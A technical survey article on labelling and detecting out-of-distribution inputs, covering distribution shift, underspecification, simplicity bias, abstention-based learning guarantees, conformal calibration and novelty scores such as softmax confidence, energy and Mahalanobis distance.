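# Labelling out-of-distribution inputs with classifiers and critics

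## What makes an input out-of-distribution, and why its label may be open

Out-of-distribution labelling means giving correct labels to inputs that differ from the examples a classifier learned from. A classifier is a program that maps an input, such as a photograph or a conversation, to one label from a fixed list. It learns this mapping from labelled examples, and developers usually test it on more examples from the same source. In use, it often receives inputs from other sources, such as another hospital's scanner, a city with different lane markings, or speakers with an unfamiliar accent. Its accuracy can then fall while its confidence stays high. Researchers have responded by withholding doubtful labels, detecting unfamiliar inputs, comparing several classifiers, and adding a critic, a model that judges another model's label or answer.

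### Distributions and shifts

The training distribution is the population of inputs that supplied the labelled training examples. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different population. Most machine learning models rely on the assumption that no input will be OOD, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

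A distribution over labelled inputs has two parts: P(X), how often each kind of input X occurs, and P(Y | X), the probability of each label Y for a given input. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of typed characters replacing handwritten ones and cartoons replacing photographs, where a cartoon of a cat still has the label "cat". In semantic shift, some inputs belong to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. Real shifts often also involve a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not afterwards.

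A large pretrained model has no single training distribution. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) lists the usual stages (broad pretraining, instruction examples, preference data, and sometimes fine-tuning for one task) and points out that an input can be OOD for some of them but not others. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) treats the fine-tuning data as the training distribution. This convention suits labelling because the model learns the task from those data. A language model may have learned a lot about some type of fraud in pretraining, but if its fine-tuning data include no cases of that type labelled "fraud", such a case is still OOD under this convention.

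Testing then requires control over the labelled data. It is hard to find inputs that are certainly outside the training distribution of existing guard models, which are critics that flag unsafe conversations. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by training new guard models from a pretrained model on a narrow labelled set that excludes every kind of failure in the tests.

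### Settled, open and impossible labels

An input can be OOD and still be easy to label. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand. At least two hypotheses, or labelling rules, fit those photographs perfectly, one based on the animal and the other on the background. A photograph of a cow on an alpine meadow at dusk would be unlike anything in the training set, but both rules would label it "cow", so the training data determine its label if we consider only these two rules.

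For a photograph of a cow in the desert, a rule that goes by the animal gives "cow" and a rule that goes by the background gives "camel". Any person would correctly answer "cow", but nothing in the training photographs favours the animal rule. Choosing it requires other information, such as the label of one desert cow.

Under semantic shift, none of the classifier's labels is correct for the input. Li and colleagues describe a cat-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. It will output "cat" or "dog", and may do so with high confidence if the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. Choosing a better hypothesis cannot help, because every hypothesis maps to the same two labels. The only correct response is abstention, which means declining to label the input.

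### Why held-out data cannot choose

The desert cow is an instance of underspecification: several hypotheses fit the training data equally well but label new inputs differently. Lee and colleagues make this precise with the set of near-optimal hypotheses,

F^ε = {f : training risk of f ≤ ε}.

Here "training risk" is the expected loss over the whole training distribution, including examples the classifier has not seen. If the loss counts errors, the risk is the error rate.

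If two rules in the set disagree on an input, at least one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs from the training distribution, or 2% when ε = 0.01. The same two rules may disagree on every desert cow. Held-out examples from the original source only measure risk on that source, which is already below ε for both rules, so they cannot show which rule is right in the desert. Collecting more of them helps only if the source contains some inputs on which the rules disagree. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a desert cow, the background rule has a risk of 0.0001, well below ε, and a held-out sample of 1,000 photographs has about a 90% chance of containing no desert cow.

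The random seed used in training can change the labels a classifier gives to out-of-distribution inputs, even when it barely changes accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the seed. On ImageNet, the photograph collection used for training, the copies had an accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The standard deviation rose to 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings, accuracy barely varied, at about 26% for each copy, but pairs of copies gave different labels to 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

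A larger model with broad pretraining did better, but its copies still disagreed on 9% of the comparable ImageNet images and 25% of the ObjectNet images. In a medical test by the same group, two classifiers of eye disease gave nearly identical confidence profiles on the four camera types in the training data and clearly different ones on a fifth. These experiments are from 2020 and the models are old, but the argument about F^ε does not depend on the model. Retraining with new seeds probably understates the spread, since it samples only the hypotheses that one pipeline reaches.

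D'Amour and colleagues separate underspecification from a worse situation, in which the right rule is not near-optimal. For example, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous. Their judgement may rest on information missing from the photograph, so a classifier that uses the ink can beat every classifier that uses only the skin. In that case, for small enough ε, the set F^ε contains no rule that would work on unmarked skin. Searching that set will fail, whereas searching the cow-camel set could succeed because it contains the animal rule.

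No training method removes the difficulty in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, notes in a "no free lunch" remark that no algorithm is safe against arbitrary shifts. For a method to generalize, something must carry over from the old population to the new one, and the training data must vary enough to expose the cues that don't carry over.

### Why training tends to find the simplest rule

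Ordinary training returns one member of F^ε, and for neural networks it tends to be one that relies on simple features. This tendency is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed how extreme it can be, using images made of two halves. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, and a network given only the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy. But networks trained on the whole images used only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles between images left the outputs essentially the same, while shuffling the digits made the outputs no better than a random reordering.

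The bias can lower accuracy even on the training distribution. In a synthetic version, one simple feature predicted the right label 95% of the time and several complex features predicted it every time. The networks used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy. Their confidence does not reveal this reliance on the simple feature, because a network whose output does not depend on the vehicles is just as confident when they contradict the digits. By the same reasoning, a classifier that has learned the background rule would confidently label a desert cow "camel".

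Newer training methods have not solved the problem. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment with Muon, a recent optimizer that gives relatively more weight to less prominent features, and the network still did not use the vehicles. Networks used them only when the paper's method blocked each new network from reusing the main weight directions of earlier ones.

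Why simple rules win is easier to see in terms of compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a learner as choosing the rule p that minimises

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the length in bits of a description of the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper until N reaches 900 / 0.4 = 2,250 examples. In experiments with coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape the real cause of the label, the predicted switching points matched those of trained networks closely, with a correlation of 0.976.

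In the cows and camels example, animal and background predict the training labels equally well, so D is the same for both rules, and more photographs from the same source will never make up for the animal rule's longer description. More data can also do harm. When Marty and colleagues added watermarks that were complicated but highly predictive in training, networks relied on digit shape at moderate N and switched to the watermarks at large N. Pretraining should help on this account, because a model that already represents animals well needs fewer extra bits to describe the animal rule.

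Simplicity bias can therefore help as well as hurt. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, adjusted its strength in CLIP, an image model pretrained on pictures with captions. After fine-tuning, versions with a stronger bias generalised better to OOD images. The bias helps if the simple feature is the one that still predicts the label after the shift, and we can't tell that from the training data.

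### Three goals that are easy to confuse

Labelling an input correctly, noticing that it is new, and predicting that its label is wrong are separate tasks. A cow-camel classifier that has learned the background rule shows how they come apart:

| Input | Is it new? | Correct label | Output | Is the output wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass, from the training source | No | Cow | Cow | No |
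| Blurred camel on sand, from the training source | No | Camel | Cow | Yes |
| Cow on an alpine meadow at dusk | Yes | Cow | Cow | No |
| Cow in the desert | Yes | Cow | Camel | Yes |
| Airplane on sand | Yes | None | Camel | Yes |

A perfect novelty detector would flag the correctly labelled alpine cow and pass the incorrectly labelled blurred camel. An early and influential paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), presented error detection and novelty detection as related problems and used the same confidence score for both. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) objected that many researchers promised to catch errors but tested only for novelty. They argued that a method meant to catch wrong labels should be tested on whether it catches them.

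How easily detectors notice a shift can be a poor guide to how much it harms predictions. *CURE-OOD* (2026) compared the two for predictions of patient survival, over 16 combinations of task and shift. For one of the detectors, the correlation was 0.258, and the rank correlation was only 0.050. Sixteen points are too few for the exact values to mean much, but a strong correlation would probably have shown up.

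Detecting that an input is new also doesn't settle how to handle it. A classifier needs a better hypothesis to label the desert cow, but it should refuse to label the airplane. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that common detectors separated familiar from new images well but gave overlapping scores to very different kinds of new image. They also proved that no single score can distinguish every pair of distinct distributions.

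Researchers disagree about which inputs a classifier should try to label. Some say it should label every covariate-shifted input, and detectors should look only for new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) replies that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to damage that makes the task meaningless, and that inputs damaged that badly should be rejected. That seems correct, though it means that whoever builds a benchmark partly decides what counts as "OOD" in it.

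### How to read the scores

A detector gives each input a score, and its user sets a threshold above which an input counts as new. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen new input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three new ones score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The new input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

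A classifier can perform well on average over thresholds but poorly at the one threshold whose false-positive rate a user can accept. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at that threshold. For example, suppose a safety monitor is tested on 1,000 safe conversations and 200 unsafe ones, with a permitted false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold is then set so that the monitor flags ten safe conversations. If 120 unsafe conversations score above it, recall is 60%.

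FPR@95 reverses the positive and negative classes, which causes much confusion. Yang and colleagues explain that novelty research usually treats familiar inputs as the positive class. The tester sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR@95 is the share of new inputs that also pass, so lower is better. If 950 of 1,000 familiar inputs and 150 of 500 new ones pass, FPR@95 is 30%. When novelty is the positive class, the same detector has 70% recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

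Worst-group accuracy measures labelling rather than detection. The tester divides the inputs into groups, usually by label and spurious feature together, and reports the accuracy in the worst one. In Waterbirds, a common benchmark, the classifier labels birds as waterbirds or landbirds, and the background varies. Suppose 900 of 1,000 test images have the expected background, and the classifier labels 98% of them correctly. It also correctly labels 60% of the 50 images of landbirds on water and 40% of the 50 images of waterbirds on land. Its overall accuracy is 93.2%, and its worst-group accuracy is 40%.

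## When a label can be guaranteed and when to withhold it

Covariate shift is the easiest shift to correct, because the labelling rule stays the same and only the frequencies of inputs change. If every kind of new input also occurs in the training distribution, the old labelled examples can still measure errors on the new population. Each example gets an importance weight,

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x),

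which is how common input x is in the new population relative to training. Since p_train(x) · w(x) = p_new(x), the weighted average loss over training examples estimates the loss on new inputs.

Suppose 90% of the training scans come from scanner A and 10% from scanner B, and a new hospital has the opposite mix. A classifier with an error rate of 2% on A and 20% on B is wrong on 3.8% of the training distribution. Weighting scans from A by 1/9 and scans from B by 9 gives an error rate of 18.2%, which is the rate at the new hospital.

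Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points to a common heuristic for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For 900 scans from A and 100 from B, it gives 123, so the 1,000 weighted scans give an estimate about as precise as 123 scans from the new hospital would.

If the new hospital also has a scanner C that is missing from the training data, p_train(x) is zero for its scans, so the weight is undefined and no old example can represent them. If C produces 30% of the new scans, it could add anything from 0 to 30 percentage points to the error rate, and more data from A and B will not narrow that range.

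### Labels that the data force

An assumption about the labelling rule can determine labels even where p_train is zero. Suppose a classifier labels a number x positive if x is at least some threshold t. The negative training examples go up to 2, and the positive ones run from 5 to 6. Every t above 2 and up to 5 fits these data and makes x = 1 negative and x = 7 positive, so both labels are determined. The label of x = 3.5 is not, because a threshold of 3 makes it positive and a threshold of 4 makes it negative.

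A classifier can label an input only when all the hypotheses that fit the training data agree on its label, and abstain otherwise. If the correct rule belongs to the hypothesis class and the training labels are right, the correct rule is one of the hypotheses that agree, so every label issued is correct. This holds regardless of where the new inputs come from.

How many inputs have a guaranteed label depends on the hypothesis class. With thresholds, even x = 1,000 is certainly positive. With intervals that label the points inside them positive, x = 7 could be either, since the interval could end at 6 or at 8. But x = 1 must still be negative, because an interval containing both 1 and the positive example at 5 would also contain the negative example at 2.

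If the class contains every function, the rule abstains on every unseen input. Any function that fits the data still fits if we change its label at one unseen x, so the class contains two fitting functions that disagree at x. A neural network flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels is close to this extreme. A larger class is more likely to contain the correct function, but it lets the rule label fewer inputs.

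### Guarantees under arbitrary shift

Requiring zero errors can be too strict, even for simple concept classes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1990 result that learning rectangles with no errors and few abstentions takes an exponential number of examples, even without distribution shift. The paper therefore allows a small rate of errors and abstentions, in a framework called PQ learning.

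P is the training distribution and Q the new one. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs that it is willing to label. For any P and Q, with probability at least 1 − δ, the result must satisfy

Pr_P[x ∉ S] + Pr_Q[x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε,

where f is the correct rule. The first term is the abstention rate on old inputs and the second is the rate of wrong labels on new ones.

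The definition does not limit how often the learner abstains on new inputs, because Q may consist entirely of inputs whose labels are open. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a limit when the old and new populations overlap. For example, if no new input has an importance weight above 3 and the learner abstains on 1% of old inputs, it abstains on at most 3% of new ones.

The error term ε is the number of wrong labels divided by the number of all new inputs, including those the learner doesn't label. If ε is 0.05 and the learner labels only 10% of the new inputs, up to half of those labels could be wrong.

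Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the class for a rival that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the new inputs as possible.
3. Withhold labels wherever h and the rival disagree.
4. Repeat until no rival disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, counting only those that h still labels.

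Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The error guarantee holds because the correct rule is a possible rival. If h still mislabelled more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, the search would have found the correct rule, or a rival that disagreed with h even more, and continued. In the cows and camels example, if h is the background rule and desert cows are common among the new photographs, the animal rule is a rival, so Rejectron withholds labels for the desert cows.

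The unlabelled new inputs are essential because a spammer who finds one misclassified image can submit it thousands of times, and a method that fixes S in advance cannot respond. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack with handwritten letters. They also trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower and upper case. A variant of the algorithm kept accuracy high, and most of the inputs it rejected were the attacker's images or capital letters.

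The price is a large sample. With n labelled and n unlabelled examples, the theorem bounds abstention on P by ε* and errors on Q by 2ε*, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds, d is 1, so with δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000 the bound allows errors on 19% of new inputs. With a million examples of each kind, it allows 2.2%. Better constants might lower these percentages, but Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate.

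The guarantee assumes that the true labelling function f is the same for old and new inputs and belongs to the known class. If the best available rule has an error rate of η on both old and new inputs, no learner can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions below the order of √η (√η is 10% when η is 1%). The classifier can also abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. The paper advises against using PQ learning for a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people, and recommends collecting more diverse data instead.

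Computation is also an obstacle, because Rejectron repeatedly needs the classifier with the fewest errors on a given data set. Finding that classifier is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifiers (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*). Ordinary neural network training is not guaranteed to find it, so the proof does not cover a version of Rejectron that uses such training.

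### Rejecting the whole population

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for faster algorithms by allowing a cruder form of abstention. Their learner either accepts the new population and returns a classifier with error at most ε on it, or rejects the entire population. If the old and new inputs have the same distribution, the learner must accept with high probability.

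In the threshold example, such a learner could count the new inputs between 2 and 5 and accept if there were almost none. Another of the paper's methods compares averages of the inputs and of their products with the values expected from the training distribution, and rejects if they differ too much. The definition allows the learner to reject even harmless shifts, such as one where all new inputs lie between 7 and 8 and their labels are certain. A PQ learner can also do better when only a tenth of the new inputs are strange, because it can withhold labels for that tenth alone.

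These algorithms require strong assumptions about the training inputs but none about the new ones. For halfspaces, which label inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, one algorithm runs in time d^O(log 1/ε) if the training inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. Convex sets are harder to learn. For a fixed error rate, ordinary learning takes roughly 2^√d time, whereas any learner with this guarantee needs time exponential in d.

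The assumptions about the training distribution are necessary. Klivans and colleagues proved in 2026 that, without them, testable learning is computationally as hard as PQ learning. A learner that rejects a population has detected a difference between old and new inputs, so they run it repeatedly on smaller regions of the input space to turn rejections of whole populations into decisions about single inputs. An efficient testable learner for halfspaces would therefore also give efficient algorithms for problems that have long lacked them. They also showed that a learner can avoid this difficulty for halfspaces if it can request labels for inputs of its own choice, within the range of the training distribution, before it sees the new population.

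### Stopping partway through a task

A wrong action can lead a robot or game-playing program into states where further mistakes are likely. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's demonstrations. The learner sees the expert's states and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's states in the new environment. It follows a base policy (a rule for choosing actions) until any of a few "validator" policies, which also fit the demonstrations, would choose a different action. It then stops or hands control to the expert.

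If the expert is deterministic and belongs to the policy class, the method rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new environment it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. Task length affects the number of demonstrations needed only through the maximum total cost and the size of the policy class. Applying Rejectron separately at each step would multiply the number of demonstrations needed by the square of the number of steps.

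Goel and colleagues tested a practical approximation with handover to the expert. The middle column below shows what share of the performance gap between the base policy and the expert the approximation closed in the new environment.

| Environment and shift | Gap closed | Training-environment episodes with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber, harder mode | 98% | 6.2% |
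| Freeway, harder mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders, harder mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker, motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The experiments replaced the full set of fitting policies with a small pool of trained ones, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. The paper's way of selecting validators clearly beat a random choice from the same pool only in Pendulum. The method closed none of the gap when the shift was a single shove at the start of a BipedalWalker episode, because the later states resembled those in training. In a very different environment, the method may stop in nearly every episode. It also needs recordings of an expert in that environment, which may not exist before deployment.

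### Withholding labels by confidence

A simpler approach needs only a trained classifier and a confidence score. It dates back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of r. If the most likely label is right with probability p, issuing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should issue it when p ≥ 1 − r. With r = 0.1, the classifier abstains when p is below 0.9.

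This rule minimises the expected loss if p is the true probability, but a classifier has only an estimate. The usual estimate is the largest softmax output, which is the highest class probability the network computes. Some methods instead use the input's distance from training examples. No reasonable threshold would stop a confident error, such as labelling a cow in the desert "camel" with an estimated probability of 99%.

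Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of inputs that get a label, and usually lowers accuracy on those inputs. The accuracy-coverage curve plots this trade-off. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares this curve with the one a perfect ordering would give, in which every correctly labelled input scores above every incorrectly labelled one. If accuracy over all inputs is a, the perfect ordering gives 100% accuracy up to coverage a, and a/c at any higher coverage c. With a = 0.8, the ideal accuracy at 90% coverage is 88.9%, so a classifier that reaches 84% there has a gap of 4.9 points.

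Ambiguous inputs, weak models and small test sets all contribute to the gap, but the most instructive cause is bad ranking, where the classifier gives some wrong labels more confidence than right ones. Developers often recalibrate a classifier so that labels given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, the classifier still labels the same inputs at each level of coverage, so the gap cannot narrow. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling, the most common method, made confidence more accurate but barely changed the gap. Deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, narrowed it the most.

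They then tested three kinds of shift. In the two-moons data set, where the two classes form interlocking crescents, they sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees, or moved them sideways and down. They also corrupted photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, and tested tumour images from a new hospital. The stronger the shift, the further the curve fell below the one for a perfect ordering. Since the perfect ordering already allows for lower overall accuracy, the confidence scores had also become worse at picking out the errors.

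The two-moons test is harsher than pure covariate shift, although the paper calls it that. Points keep their labels as they move sideways, and part of one crescent lands where the other used to be. The correct label there changes, so a classifier that learned the old data perfectly will be confidently wrong in that region.

The hospital test is more realistic. It uses Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph nodes from patients with breast cancer, as prepared for *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for real-world shifts. Each input is a 96 × 96 pixel patch, and the label is whether the central 32 × 32 pixels contain tumour tissue. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and another 33,560 from the same slides are used to measure accuracy without a shift. Two other hospitals supply 34,904 and 85,054 patches. The shift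 probably comes mainly from differences in how hospitals stain tissue.

In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a standard image network trained from scratch correctly labelled 96.6% of new patches from the training hospitals, but only 78.7% and 67.3% at the other two hospitals. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing would give about 50%. Avoiding every error at the worst hospital would mean withholding about a third of the labels, even with a perfect ranking of which labels are most likely to be wrong. Importance weights may not help much, because the old and new populations barely overlap if the stain alone reveals which hospital a patch came from.

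### Restoring a promised error rate

To guarantee a maximum error rate for a threshold, a developer can run the classifier on labelled calibration examples that it did not train on and compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate above the threshold. If a single threshold accepts 59 calibration examples and all 59 labels are right, the developer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. Testing many thresholds and keeping the best requires more examples. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size, which raises the minimum number of error-free accepted examples from 59 to 171.

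On CIFAR-10, a simpler set with ten classes, the best score labelled 84.8% of the test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those, using 1,000 calibration images and a 5% limit. With 250 calibration images, a score based on feature distance could not meet the limit at any threshold. Gogulapati states that the guarantee requires calibration and future images to be independent draws from the same population.

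In the scanner example, suppose the error rates of 2% and 20% apply to scans above the threshold, and the same share of scans from each scanner passes it. The error rate above the threshold is then 3.8% at the old hospital, which meets a 5% limit, and 18.2% at the new one, which does not. The hospitals differ only in their mix of inputs, and the classifier, the threshold and the correct labelling rule are the same at both.

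The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the new inputs and reset the threshold. Without new labels, the calibration examples need importance weights. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced these weights to conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of labels guaranteed to contain the right one with, say, 90% probability. The ordinary method scores how badly each calibration example fits its true label, finds a cutoff that about 90% of those scores stay below, and includes every label whose score for the new input is below the cutoff. Its guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and new examples is equally likely. The corrected method weights each calibration score in proportion to w(x), the ratio of the input's probability density among the new inputs to its density among the calibration inputs.

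Weighting restores the guarantee if the developer knows the weights. In practice, the developer usually has to estimate them from unlabelled old and new inputs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends weighting to other kinds of error and requires an upper limit on the weights. Capping large weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it, and the largest weights belong to the new inputs that were rarest in training.

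Even when label sets have a 90% guarantee, fewer than 90% of the accepted single labels may be right. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes two error rates for accepted labels. If a classifier accepts 100 of 1,000 inputs and mislabels 40 of them, its marginal risk is 4% (40 of all 1,000 inputs) and its selective risk is 40% (40 of the 100 accepted). The method can control either risk, and a version with importance weights handles covariate shift. To keep marginal risk at or below a chosen level α, the method computes a number E ≥ 0 for each input such that the average of L · E is at most 1, where L is the unknown loss from accepting the label. It accepts the label when E ≥ 1/α. For every accepted input, L is at most α · L · E, so the loss from accepted labels, averaged over all inputs, is at most α.

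A classifier can satisfy either limit by labelling almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies two guarantees together, that at most a share α of the issued labels is wrong and that coverage on the new population is at least β. The developer can measure coverage on unlabelled new inputs, but must estimate the error rate from old labelled examples and their weights. The paper proves that if the developer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no method can certify both guarantees in general, however much data there is. Certification is possible under a stronger assumption, for example that the weight is constant within each of a few groups of inputs fixed in advance.

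Liu and colleagues then tested their method in 1,024 synthetic settings. It certified 583 with exact weights but only 8 with estimated weights, and both promises held in every setting it certified. A method that treated its estimates as exact detectably broke the double promise in 662 settings. Weighted conformal prediction, which is not designed to meet both promises, detectably broke it in 40. When they applied the certificate to a question-answering system moved from SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia passages, to NewsQA, which uses news articles, it certified no threshold.

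## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a single classifier

A novelty detector can score each input as it arrives, whereas importance weights require a sample of the new population. Most detectors compute the score from quantities inside a trained classifier, so they need no retraining and little extra computation.

### The main scores

A neural network classifier first turns an input into a list of numbers called features, then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

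p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest probability the classifier assigns to any class, and a low value suggests that the input is unfamiliar. MSP is a poor estimate of how often the label is right. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Real digits usually scored higher, so MSP still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

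Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5 and 1 give probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%, and so do logits of 9 and 5. The energy score also reflects their overall size:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The energy is −5.02 for the first pair and −9.02 for the second, and a higher energy suggests that the input is new. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), a familiar image and a new one have nearly equal confidences (1.0 and 0.99) but clearly different energies (−11.19 and −7.11).

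The Mahalanobis score ignores the logits and measures how far the features lie from those of the nearest class:

D²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Here h(x) is the list of features, μ_c is its average over training examples of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary a lot.

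Suppose a cow-camel classifier has only two features, h₁ and h₂. Cows average (1, 0) and camels (−1, 0). Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 0.25. If the two animals are equally common, the correct logits are h₁ for cow and −h₁ for camel. h₂ does not appear in the logits because it does not help to tell the animals apart.

A new input has the features (2, 2). Its logits are 2 and −2, so its MSP is 7.39 / 7.52, or 0.98. Its squared distance from the cows is (2 − 1)² / 1 + 2² / 0.25 = 17, and from the camels it is 25, so D² = 17. Only about one cow in 5,000 lies that far from the average cow. The average cow, with a distance of zero, has an MSP of only 0.88, so the strange input looks more familiar than the average cow when judged by confidence. The energy scores give the same ranking, at −2.02 for the strange input and −1.13 for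 the average cow.

A generative model learns the distribution of the training inputs without labels. It estimates p(x), the likelihood of an input, and the detector flags inputs for which p(x) is low. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is new depends on the ratio p_new(x) / p_train(x), and the model estimates only p_train(x).

Li and colleagues show that a better model of the training data can be a worse detector. In their example, familiar inputs come from a normal distribution around 0 and new ones from a normal distribution around 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags a familiar −2 as readily as a new 2, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below zero gives lower likelihoods to larger numbers, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible.

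Likelihood also depends on how finely the model divides up the inputs. If a collection has equal numbers of cats and dogs, split evenly among 10 cat breeds and 1,000 dog breeds, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breed frequencies would then rank every dog as more novel than every cat. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on real images. It often accurately reconstructed pictures of textures although its training data contained none, so its reconstruction loss failed to flag them.

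### The "wrong questions" objection

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers do not test whether an input comes from a different population. MSP and energy measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to give, so they can flag a familiar input that is hard to label. Mahalanobis distance measures whether the features are unusual, so it can miss a new input with ordinary features.

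Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the 1,000 trained classes, so a classifier's predictions are rightly uncertain. These photographs come from the training distribution, but methods that score images by their logits often labelled them out-of-distribution. These methods separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from untrained classes, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

New inputs also often receive confident labels. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models on new images from ImageNet-OOD, a texture dataset, and a dataset of plant and animal photographs. They measured FPR@95, the share of new images accepted as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. It averaged 66.5% for maximum softmax probability (MSP) and above 60% for the other logit scores. The largest model, pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, still accepted between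 45% and 56% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar, depending on the score.

One language test used a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The detectors accepted as familiar about 95% of sentence pairs from a different source, based on image captions. This counts only weakly against the detectors, because those pairs use the same three labels as the training data and a good classifier should label most of them.

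Feature-based detection fails when training doesn't require the network to learn the relevant features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. The task hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats, and when they showed the network dogs, its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

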